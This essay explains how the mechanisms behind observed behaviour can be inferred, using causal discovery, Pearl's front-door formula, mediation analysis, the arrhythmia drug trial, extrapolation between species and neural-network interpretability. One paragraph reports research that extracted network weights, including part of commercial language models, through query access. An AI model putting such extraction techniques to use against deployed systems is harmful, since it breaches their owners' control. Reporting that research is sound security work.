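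Algorithms for *causal discovery* try to identify which measured variables affect which others. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published an influential one in 1991. Suppose that X, M and Y all vary partly at random, and that X and Y are correlated overall but not among cases with the same value of M. Three arrangements would produce this pattern, and the algorithm returns all of them: X affects M, which affects Y; Y affects M, which affects X; or M affects both X and Y. It excludes an arrangement in which X and Y separately affect M, because X and Y would then be uncorrelated overall. The result depends on the assumptions that no unmeasured variable affects more than one of X, M and Y, and that no effects cancel exactly.

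Here somebody had already thought of measuring M. Marone's argument is about concepts that are not in the data, but some algorithms add those too. In 2006 Ricardo Silva and colleagues described a method that infers unmeasured variables from patterns in the correlations among measured ones, much like the pattern in Miller's rank-one table for thirst. Such a method can indicate that one hidden variable would explain the measurements, but not what that variable is. Marone is therefore right that the algorithm doesn't supply the concept of thirst, but wrong if he means that no rule can lead from data to an unmeasured variable.

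Richard Doyle's *Reasoning About Hidden Mechanisms* describes a 1980s program that came closer to what Bunge had in mind. The program formed hypotheses about what is inside a device. It listed possible causal structures, ranked the types of hypothesis, and used physical constraints to keep the list short. One of its test cases was the pocket tyre gauge. Air from the tyre pushes out a marked bar, which stays out even after the driver takes the gauge off the valve and the pressure is gone. If the bar were fixed to a piston with a spring behind it, the spring would pull it back. In the usual design the piston only pushes against a loose bar, so the spring returns the piston and leaves the bar where it was. The program searched for such mechanisms by rule, but Doyle had to supply the kinds of structure and the constraints.

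Other researchers automated the testing as well. In 2004 Ross King and colleagues described a laboratory robot that studied what particular yeast genes do. It started from a model of the relevant chemistry that King's group had given it. It generated hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, grew yeast with one gene missing, and discarded the hypotheses that failed.

Bunge might reply that these programs solve only routine problems. Marone restricts the claim in this way when he writes that there are no algorithms for "the most fascinating inverse problems". He also says that a satisfactorily solved problem is no longer scientific, and that professionals such as doctors can diagnose by protocol or even by algorithm because researchers have already done the hard part. But then a problem stops counting as an example as soon as somebody finds an algorithm for it, so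 the claim may be true only by definition.

Bunge's case against computers has a similar weakness. Budeguer (2025), in *¿Pueden pensar las computadoras?*, quotes his argument that machines cannot discover problems, because there are no known rules for formulating them and we cannot program a computer to follow a rule we don't know. This assumes that all of a computer's useful abilities come from rules a programmer could state, which isn't true of programs that learn from examples. A machine might well propose a good mechanism even if nobody could state a rule for doing so.

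Neither an algorithm nor a person can pick out one mechanism from behaviour alone when several mechanisms would behave identically. This claim is weaker than Bunge's, and it is consistent with all these examples. An algorithm that returns a single answer has to rely on assumptions about which mechanisms are possible or likely.

### Recovering a neural network's weights

Under strong enough assumptions, an input-output relation can reveal much of the mechanism that produces it. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and a constant, applies a fixed curve to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one layer of units between input and output that use the S-shaped curve tanh. He proved that if such a network has no redundant units, its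 input-output relation determines all its weights, apart from some simple rearrangements that leave the relation unchanged.

Charles Fefferman extended the result in 1994 to networks with any number of layers. For almost every choice of weights, the outputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and the weights. His proof treats the inputs as complex numbers. The tanh function becomes infinite at certain complex inputs, and the pattern of those points reveals the layers one after another.

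Reordering the units of a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, since tanh(−z) = −tanh z. A layer of three units has 6 possible orders and 8 possible choices of sign, so 48 sets of weights give exactly the same outputs.

Many networks use a different curve, called ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. These networks allow rescaling instead of sign changes. For instance,

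3 × max(0, 2X − 4) = 6 × max(0, X − 2)

Both sides are zero until X reaches 2 and then rise with a slope of 6. As in the metal case, the data determine the product of the two gains but not the individual gains. The bend at X = 2 also shows where the unit switches on, which a purely linear chain cannot show. Some ReLU networks have further equivalents. For example, if a unit's sum never rises above zero, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the output.

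Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov used such bends in 2020 to copy networks that they could only query. They recovered a network with 100,000 weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits, from about 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million. In 2024 Carlini and another group recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's commercial language models through the company's public interface, though only up to a change of coordinates.

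These results are consistent with the filter example because Sussmann and Fefferman assumed that the system was a layered network with a known curve. A large enough table of stored answers could match the same outputs to any practical precision without any units, and a researcher who allowed for that possibility could not rule it out from the outputs. Fefferman's theorem also requires exact outputs, but real measurements are rounded, and two quite different sets of weights may give almost the same outputs. Even when every weight is known, researchers can disagree about which groups of units work together to produce a result.

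### What narrows the options

The easiest way to narrow the options is to use assumptions from prior theory, but the answer is no better than those assumptions. Oxford Mathematics' *I is for Inverse Problems* describes *regularisation*, a common technique that chooses the smallest or smoothest solution that fits the data, or the one closest to a current guess. For two amplifiers whose gains multiply to 6, choosing the pair with the smallest sum of squares gives about 2.45 for each. This answer is unique, but it is wrong unless the two gains really are equal. The article notes that the choice of which solution to prefer is always somewhat arbitrary.

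The Bayesian alternative assigns a probability to each possible solution. Suppose the factory took two amplifiers at random from a large stock in which a third have a gain of 2, a third have 3, a sixth have 1 and a sixth have 6. Given that Y = 6X, the gains in order are 2 and 3 with probability 40%, 3 and 2 with probability 40%, 1 and 6 with probability 10%, and 6 and 1 with probability 10%. Unlike a single guess, these probabilities show what remains uncertain. But all four solutions predict the same output, so further measurements of it would not change their probabilities.

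Varying the conditions can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behaviour under the original ones, as a rise in buyers' incomes did in the tax market. Townsend and his colleagues later designed experiments that slow down different parts of a task separately and in combination, because comparisons made one at a time often respond differently to the combination than comparisons made all at once. But more variation of the same kind may be useless; for example, no choice of input voltage will reveal the order of the filters.

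An intervention inside the system will show which filter comes second. The engineer can cut the wire between the filters and connect a steady 1-volt supply to the second one. After one second, the output will reach 0.63 volts if that filter has a time constant of 1 second, but only 0.18 volts if its time constant is 5 seconds.

A measurement inside the system may be enough without any cutting. Anderson thought physiological evidence could settle whether mental images are pictures, even though behaviour could not. In 1995 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues reported that when people imagined larger objects, activity in the first visual area of the cortex shifted much as it does when people see larger objects. Pylyshyn was not convinced, because brain activity laid out like a picture need not be what people use to answer questions about the image.

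The filters are a small example of the same difficulty. An engineer who measures 0.18 volts inside the case one second after the input jumps to 1 volt can rule out the series circuit with the 1-second filter first. But the 5-second filter gives that reading both when it comes first in series and when the filters are side by side, so the engineer still has to find out where the wire leads.

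## What measuring an intermediate variable adds

An engineer who measures the voltage between two filters is trying to find out how the case is built. Measuring an intermediate variable can also help somebody who cares only about the input and the output, because it sometimes shows how much the input affects the output when records of those two alone cannot.

### Smoking, tar and cancer

Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers. Smoking may cause the disease, or a gene may both give people a craving for nicotine and make them prone to cancer. If nobody can measure the gene, data on smoking and cancer alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, showed that under certain assumptions, also measuring the tar in people's lungs would be enough to tell them apart.

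Let X be 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, let M be 1 for people with tar deposits, and let Y be 1 for people who develop cancer. P(y | x) is the probability of y among people who happen to have the value x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody set X to x by an intervention. Pearl's *front-door formula* calculates the second from records alone:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

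The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every value of the variable below it. The symbol x′ runs through both values of X, whichever one the intervention sets. The formula is correct under three conditions:

1. Every causal path from X to Y passes through M.
2. There is no *back-door path* between X and M, meaning a link that runs through a cause of X, such as a common cause of the two.
3. X blocks every back-door path between M and Y, so that among people with the same X, those with and without tar are otherwise comparable.

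Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population smokes, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. The table shows how many people in each group develop cancer.

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 20% | 40% |
| Smokers | 60% | 80% |

The overall rate among smokers is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78, and among non-smokers it is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22. The raw difference is 0.56.

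To use the formula, we start with the effect of smoking on tar. By condition 2 this is just the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. The effect of tar on cancer needs more care, because most people with tar are smokers and so are more likely to have the gene. We therefore compare people within each row of the table and average the two rows. This gives a risk of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6 with tar and ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4 without it. Putting the steps together,

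P(y = 1 | do(x = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

P(y = 1 | do(x = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42

Smoking therefore raises the risk of cancer by 0.16, less than a third of the raw difference.

These figures would arise in a population where 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the gene. Everybody starts with a risk of 0.15, tar adds 0.2, and the gene adds 0.5. Tar and the gene are each 80 percentage points more common in smokers, so tar adds 0.16 to the difference in risk between the groups and the gene adds 0.40.

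Statisticians had long warned researchers not to adjust for anything the treatment affects, and the table shows why. Among people with the same amount of tar, the difference between smokers and non-smokers is 0.40 in both columns. That difference is only the effect of the gene, because holding tar fixed removes the whole effect of smoking. The front-door formula avoids this mistake by using tar in two separate steps.

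When all the relations are linear, the formula reduces to multiplying two slopes. In the earlier example of the noisy amplifiers, where M = 2X + U and Y = 3M + V, suppose that whatever produces the input also disturbs the second amplifier, so that V tends to rise by 4 when X rises by 1. A line fitted to the records of X and Y then has a slope of 10. But M rises by 2 for each unit of X, and among cases with the same X, Y rises by 3 for each unit of M. Multiplying these two slopes gives 6, the true effect of X on Y.

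### What the formula assumes

The same table could come from a population without the gene, in which smoking adds 0.40 to the risk of cancer by some route other than tar. The true effect of smoking would then be 0.56, but the formula would give 0.16. No further data on these three variables could expose the error. Measuring tar therefore replaces the assumption that no hidden gene matters with the assumption that tar is the only route from smoking to cancer. Pearl said that his example depends on this second assumption, and that observational studies usually cannot test such assumptions. The assumption is doubtful because real tobacco smoke also contains carcinogenic gases.

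The formula also requires some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it, as *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) points out. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, two cells of the table would be empty. According to the same work, researchers have rarely applied the front-door criterion, and almost never in the social sciences. It is hard to find a variable that carries an entire effect and shares no hidden causes with either the cause or the outcome.

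Researchers can relax some of the conditions. Dusty work, for example, might put tar in people's lungs and also cause cancer in other ways. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) explains a version of the formula for researchers who have recorded such factors and can compare people in similar jobs. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) deals with the harder case in which nobody has recorded these factors. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives a broader set of conditions under which the original formula remains correct.

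Several intermediate measurements can make it possible to calculate an effect when one would not be enough. In another of Pearl's examples, farmers decide which plots to fumigate against eelworms, tiny worms that damage oats. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody counted, and birds that eat the worms make the effect of fumigation even harder to isolate. A researcher who counts the eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season can still calculate the total effect of fumigation on the harvest. The calculation becomes impossible if something unmeasured affects both the final count and the harvest.

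### Direct and indirect effects

If smoking also harms people by routes other than tar, a researcher may want to know how much harm each route causes. *Mediation analysis* divides the effect of X on Y into an *indirect effect*, which passes through M, and a *direct effect*, which does not. A direct effect may still involve many unmeasured steps.

Suppose that somebody fits the metal case with an extra wire that adds the input voltage straight to the output, so that M = 2X and Y = 3M + X. Raising X from 0 to 1 now raises Y by 7. To divide up the 7, let M(x) be the value that M takes when X is x, and let Y(x, m) be the output when X is x and M is m. Then

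direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

To find the direct effect, we change X but hold M at 0, the value it would have had without the change, and Y rises by 1. To find the indirect effect, we leave X at 0 but set M to 2, the value it would have had if X had changed, and Y rises by 6. In a population, researchers average these effects over people. Statisticians call them *natural* effects to distinguish them from a *controlled* direct effect, where M is fixed at the same value for everybody.

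The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. If the output were Y = 3M + X + MX, raising X from 0 to 1 would raise Y by 9, but the direct effect would still be 1 and the indirect effect 6. The remaining 2 comes from the MX term and appears only when X and M both change, so it is not part of either effect alone.

In the metal case, we can read these effects off the equations. In an experiment on people, a researcher has to estimate them, and random assignment is not enough to estimate them all. Suppose a psychologist randomly assigns volunteers to a course on better sleep or to no course, and finds that the course adds an hour of sleep a night and raises scores on a mood questionnaire by 3 points. Random assignment makes both estimates trustworthy, but it does not show how much the extra sleep improved people's mood, because the psychologist did not randomly assign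 how long each person slept.

Suppose an hour of sleep raises mood by 1 point, and the course adds the other 2 points by giving people company. Stress makes some volunteers sleep less and also lowers their mood. Within each group, those who sleep an hour longer might therefore score 3 points higher, 1 because of the sleep and 2 because they are less stressed. A psychologist who attributes all 3 points to sleep will conclude that the course works entirely through sleep, when two-thirds of its effect comes from company.

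One remedy is to manipulate the mediator too, and in 2013 Kosuke Imai, Dustin Tingley and Teppei Yamamoto described several designs for doing this. In a *parallel design*, researchers run two experiments on randomly chosen halves of the same sample. They assign only the treatment in one, and both the treatment and the value of the mediator in the other. If the psychologist could hold everybody's sleep at seven hours in the second experiment, the course would raise mood by only 2 points. Subtracting this from the total effect of 3 points leaves an indirect effect of 1 point. The subtraction is valid only if the course's direct effect doesn't depend on how long people sleep.

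Another approach is to block the mediator. In 1978 Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields studied people who had just had teeth removed. Those whose pain had eased after a placebo felt more pain when given naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. This suggests that placebos relieve pain partly through those opioids, provided naloxone does not increase pain in some other way.

John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha welcomed such experiments in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), but argued that even experiments cannot overcome some problems that arise mainly in mediation analysis. One problem is that effects differ from person to person. Suppose the sleep course gives half the volunteers two more hours of sleep, but their mood doesn't depend on sleep. The other half sleep no longer than before, although each extra hour would have raised their mood by 2 points. Two flawless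 experiments would show that the course adds an hour of sleep on average, and that an extra hour of sleep raises mood by 1 point on average. Multiplying these averages gives an indirect effect of 1 point, yet the course improved nobody's mood through sleep.

Manipulating one mediator without disturbing others is also difficult. Sending people to bed earlier changes how much they drink and whom they talk to, as well as how long they sleep. Psychologists can seldom intervene as precisely as an engineer who cuts one wire in the metal case and leaves the rest alone.

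### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. This seemed reasonable because extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers often follow a heart attack, patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly, and sudden death usually comes from a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Several drugs reliably reduced the number of extra beats.

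The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's official record, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient first tried the drugs openly so that the researchers could find out whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. The researchers then randomly assigned the patients who responded to a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

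In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. In the final count, after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Arrhythmias, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators continued with moricizine and, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes, tried to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

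The count of extra beats was a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it changes sooner or is easier to record. The count predicted death and the drugs reduced it, but the trial showed that these two properties are not enough. Researchers can rely on a surrogate to judge a treatment only if the treatment's effect on the real outcome passes through the surrogate, or at least changes along with it. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict version of this requirement, in which knowing the treatment should not help us predict the outcome once we know the surrogate. This resembles the front-door requirement that M carry the whole effect of X.

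The trial could not show which step in the reasoning was wrong, because it measured only the drugs' total effect. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart and harmless in themselves. Or suppressing them may have saved some patients while the drugs killed more in some other way. For example, if suppression prevented one death per hundred patients, the drugs' other effects must have caused about six. The final report described the mechanism behind the excess deaths as unknown.

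The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that neither encainide nor flecainide should be used to treat patients with few or no symptoms from such arrhythmias after a heart attack. This conclusion covers two drugs in one group of patients, so it does not show that surrogates always mislead. Regulators accept the amount of HIV in the blood as a surrogate when they judge new HIV drugs, because many trials have shown that patients live longer when treatment keeps it low. Measuring the intermediate variable was also useful in the arrhythmia trial. If researchers had counted only deaths, they would have learned that the drugs were dangerous, but not that the drugs could be dangerous even while suppressing arrhythmias as doctors intended.

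### Whether medicine needs evidence of mechanisms

The arrhythmia drugs became a standard example in a dispute about how medical researchers should establish causes. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that the health sciences rely on both evidence of mechanisms and evidence that a cause makes a difference to its effect. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, states the thesis more carefully. To establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to show that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other factors that might explain the link, and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. They don't need to know how the mechanism works.

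The thesis conflicts with evidence-based medicine, which ranks kinds of evidence and puts randomised trials and reviews of them near the top. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms on the lowest level of its ranking.

Williamson's main argument is that correlations have many sources besides causation, including chance, hidden common causes, and trends that happen to coincide. Evidence of a mechanism helps rule these out. For instance, a large study found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users of mobile phones, and a Swedish study agreed, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not regard the causal claim as established. Williamson attributes this to the weak evidence for any mechanism. But the agency did conclude that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. It reached that conclusion when it reviewed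 the substance again, with little new evidence from human studies but much stronger evidence about mechanisms.

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) objects that doctors have often established that a treatment works without knowing how. People took aspirin for pain for a century before anybody identified its mechanism, and the mechanism of general anaesthesia is still poorly understood. Howick adds that reasoning from mechanisms has done great harm, citing an estimate that drugs for irregular heartbeats killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

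Researchers compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen as hormone replacement therapy after the menopause with 3,437 who did not, and the women taking it seemed to have a lower death rate. Oestrogen also appeared to lower fats in the blood and relax the blood vessels, which offered a mechanism. In 2002 a randomised trial found more heart disease and strokes among women on the therapy. The earlier comparison already contained a clue that something was wrong, because the women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. The therapy could not explain that difference, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

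Williamson replies that cases where a plausible mechanism misled doctors support his thesis, because he requires a correlation as well as a mechanism. He also allows that trials alone can sometimes establish both. If enough large, well-run trials agree and researchers can rule out other explanations, some mechanism must link the treatment to the result. Aspirin would then not be a counterexample, though he thinks trials are rarely good enough to do this. Howick considers this argument circular, because it infers the mechanism from the effect that the mechanism was supposed to help establish.

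Howick's objection has force. If good trials are enough to establish that there is a mechanism, then the thesis adds no further requirement for people who have good trials. If the thesis requires separate evidence of a mechanism, smoking seems to be a counterexample. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and recommended restrictions on it, based on studies that had not established a mechanism. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, finds this counterexample plausible. Donald Gillies proposed in 2019 that the mechanism need only be plausible. Wilde argues that defenders of the thesis cannot easily accept this, because they also hold that a causal claim explains an illness by pointing to a mechanism that actually exists. Alex Broadbent, in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), contrasts the requirement for a mechanism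 with a "black box stance", on which epidemiologists may infer causes without worrying about what lies between cause and effect.

In 2000, Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group turned out to have had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays, years before the prayer. Williamson thinks we should reject this result because nothing known to science could produce it. Howick thinks the trial fails by the ordinary standards for trials, since the differences were tiny and a researcher who looks at several outcomes will probably find one that differs by chance. Both reasons are good, but a larger trial that found a clear benefit on a single outcome would answer Howick's objection, and few doctors would adopt retroactive prayer even then.

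The two sides disagree less in practice than the dispute suggests. Howick accepts that a mechanism alone can be enough when researchers know every link and have considered what else the treatment might do. Radiotherapy shrinks large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that press on the windpipe, and trials had already shown it to be generally safe. He thinks researchers didn't need another trial to learn that patients with smaller goitres would breathe more easily. Williamson makes a similar point about a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Early studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood well how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died.

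Doctors knew more about other routes from the treatment to the outcome in these cases than they did with the arrhythmia drugs. They knew that the arrhythmia drugs suppressed extra beats, but had not ruled out that the drugs could kill in another way.

### Carrying a result to another population

Even a perfect trial shows only what a treatment did to the people who took part. Doctors usually want to treat other people, who may be older or sicker, and toxicologists often have to reason from animals to humans. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel argued that comparing mechanisms can justify applying results from one group to another.

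Steel had to address a problem he called the *extrapolator's circle*. Before using rats to find out whether a chemical causes cancer in humans, a researcher needs to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant ways. But a researcher who knew everything relevant about humans would already know whether the chemical gives them cancer, and would not need to study rats.

His answer was *comparative process tracing*. The researcher works out the mechanism in the animal in detail, then compares it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why this can save work. Some late stages are bottlenecks through which the whole effect must pass, so any earlier difference that matters will show up there, and the researcher doesn't have to examine the earlier stages one by one.

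Steel's example was aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on stored food. It causes liver cancer in several animals, but some species are much more sensitive than others. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer, but many of them were infected with hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive substance that damages DNA. Mice are resistant because another enzyme quickly makes that substance harmless, whereas rats and humans have much less of this protection. Researchers can look for the damaged DNA in people without giving anyone the poison. Finding it would not prove that the damage leads to cancer, so the animal experiments still add evidence.

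The same kind of comparison can block an inference from animals to humans. Limonene, found in orange peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats. The tumours depend on a protein that only male rats have, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer did not extend the result to humans. The agency had no human studies that measured both cancer and exposure to benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and smoke. It still concluded that the chemical causes cancer in humans, because the human mechanism closely matched the one in animals.

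A comparison of mechanisms between species can be wrong if it leaves out part of the mechanism. By 1982 researchers had established that DEHP, a plastic softener, caused cancer in animals. In 2000 the International Agency for Research on Cancer lowered its rating of the danger to humans, because DEHP seemed to cause liver tumours in rats and mice by a process that did not matter in people. By 2011 researchers had found other pathways, some of which did matter in people, and the agency raised the rating again. A species may also have an extra mechanism that cancels the effect. In the 1930s Nikolai Anitschkow had good evidence that cholesterol in food clogs the arteries of rabbits, and that humans share the mechanism responsible. But rats did not develop the disease, which suggested that some animals have a defence against it. He could not show that humans lacked such a defence.

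Francesco Guala objected in 2010 that people can extrapolate without tracing a mechanism step by step. His example was the US government's auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Researchers could treat much of what happened in a laboratory auction as a black box, as long as they had good reason to think the same things happened in the real one. Williamson accepts this, and counts process tracing as one way among others to show that two mechanisms are similar.

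Khosrowi's criticism is more damaging for economics. He distinguishes explaining an effect that people in the new population may already have experienced from predicting the effect of a policy that nobody there has tried. Aflatoxin is a case of explanation because people had already eaten it and their livers could show traces of the process, whereas an untried policy has left no traces to compare.

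Economists often try to solve this problem by adjusting for measured differences between populations. Suppose smaller classes in one school district raise test scores by 2 + 3w points, where w is the share of pupils who get extra lessons. With half the pupils in extra lessons, the gain is 3.5 points. In another district only a fifth of pupils get them, so an economist adjusting for the difference would predict a gain of 2.6 points. But if pupils there are ashamed of needing extra lessons and lose confidence, the formula might be 2 − 3w, and the gain would be only 1.4 points. Knowing w does not help the economist determine whether the sign is plus or minus. An experiment in the second district would, but it would also measure the gain directly and make the first district's results unnecessary. Khosrowi suggests that economists consider qualitative evidence instead, which here might mean asking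 pupils how they feel about the extra lessons before class sizes change.

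## Intermediate variables inside a neural network

Doctors, economists and psychologists often struggle to measure intermediate variables. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can read every number in a network while it runs and change any of them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the usual problems of inferring causes from incomplete observations therefore do not arise. But researchers still lack a set of variables that would let them understand the computation.

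Each unit in a network combines numbers from the layer before it, and the number it produces for a particular input is its *activation*. In a language model, the input is a text divided into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. The weights and activations for one sentence are a complete record of how the model computed its output, but someone reading that record might still be unable to tell whether anything in it represented the fact that the sentence was a question.

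Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the missing variables to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit both and then look for evidence of them. Hodgkin and Huxley, by contrast, had the variables but couldn't see what was in the membrane.

### Attributions and surrogate models

Many explanations of a network's output mention no internal variables. *Feature attribution* scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by how much it contributed to one output. A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to the network's behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) contrasts two popular methods of this sort, LIME and SHAP, with research on what happens inside networks.

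LIME makes many changes to one input, records the outputs, and fits a surrogate to the results. Suppose that a bank's network scores loan applications, and that close to one applicant's figures the surrogate is

score = 40 + 2 × income − 3 × debt

with income and debt in thousands of dollars. It claims that another $1,000 of income would raise this applicant's score by about 2 points. Anyone with access to the network can test this by raising the income figure and running the network again. The surrogate is an input-output relation that holds over a small range, so it may be wrong about an applicant with very different figures.

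SHAP starts from a baseline input and puts in the actual values one at a time. It does this in every possible order, at least in principle, and averages the change in output that each value makes. Suppose a network outputs 1 if both of its two inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. When both are on, whichever goes in last raises the output from 0 to 1, so each input gets a score of ½. If a second network outputs 1 when either input is on, whichever goes in first raises the output, and each input again gets ½. But switching off one input would change the first network's output and not the second's. The attributions for this case therefore leave out part of the input-output relation, as well as everything that happens inside the network.

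Researchers can also score each internal unit by how much it contributes to an output, but the score doesn't show what the unit computes. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit computes 3 + 4 and another computes 5 + 2. Each contributes 7 to the total of 14, so integrated gradients, a common attribution method, gives them the same score even though they combine different inputs.

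An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan may need only the surrogate. Behaviour can also provide clues about the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying unexpected behaviour and patterns of breakdown, because these can be signs of a particular algorithm. For example, a pupil who says that 36 + 59 is 85 probably added the columns but forgot to carry the 1.

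### Probes, learned features and circuits

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a sentence is in the past tense, then that layer contains information about tense. This claim fails if the probe does no better than guessing on new sentences. The claim is also doubtful when a similar probe can learn randomly assigned labels, since the original probe may then have memorised its examples.

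Even if a probe decodes information perfectly, the network may not use it. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One unit holds a + b, a second holds c, and a third holds a + b + c, but only the third affects the output. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, a probe can correctly read a + b from the first unit, which holds 3, but changing that value to 9 leaves the output at 6.

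Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say that activations *represent* a property only if they meet three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information. It must also be possible to make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it, by transplanting activations from an input that does have it. The unused unit in the adding network carries information but does not meet the other two criteria.

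The units of a language model, often called neurons, are hard to use as internal variables because most of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason, according to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons.

Suppose words about dogs raise neurons A and B by 1 each, while words about tax raise A by 1 and lower B by 1. A reading of 1 on A could then mean either dogs or tax. Half the sum of the two readings measures dogs, and half the difference, A minus B, measures tax. This change of coordinates is like the one relating the two orders of the filters. Real networks represent more topics than they have neurons, so the topics overlap and are harder to separate.

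Researchers look for such combinations by training another network to reproduce the original network's activations from a long list of *learned features*, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given text. They then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this apparently automatic method depends on theory, because it assumes that features are rarely active and that the original network represents them linearly.

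A learned feature begins as shorthand in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense, because it is a formula for combining activations. It becomes a hypothesis when someone claims that the network uses it and that it represents, for example, Texas. The label is probably wrong or incomplete if texts unrelated to Texas also activate the feature. If suppressing the feature doesn't change what the model writes about Texas, there is little reason to think the network uses it there.

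Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct list of features. The same method might find a single feature for dogs or separate ones for spaniels and terriers, depending on the researcher's settings. They would choose the list that best supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This seems right for deciding how finely to divide dogs, but choosing a purpose doesn't settle whether the network uses a proposed feature.

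A *circuit* is a group of features or neurons, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. Anyone who proposes a circuit claims that these parts affect one another in a certain order and that the rest of the network matters little for the task. An experimenter can test each connection by changing an earlier part and checking what happens to a later one. A circuit that passes these tests may not be the only one that accounts for the behaviour.

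### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains neural networks through their internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation concerns the network itself and not the larger program around it, which might include a search engine or several networks. An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. Saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen, describes causal steps but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms doesn't do this, although it is ontic. A *falsifiable* explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong.

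Much of this matches Bunge's conditions about processes and testing. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as mathematical objects rather than concrete systems, so Bunge would have had to look for the mechanism in the computer that runs the network.

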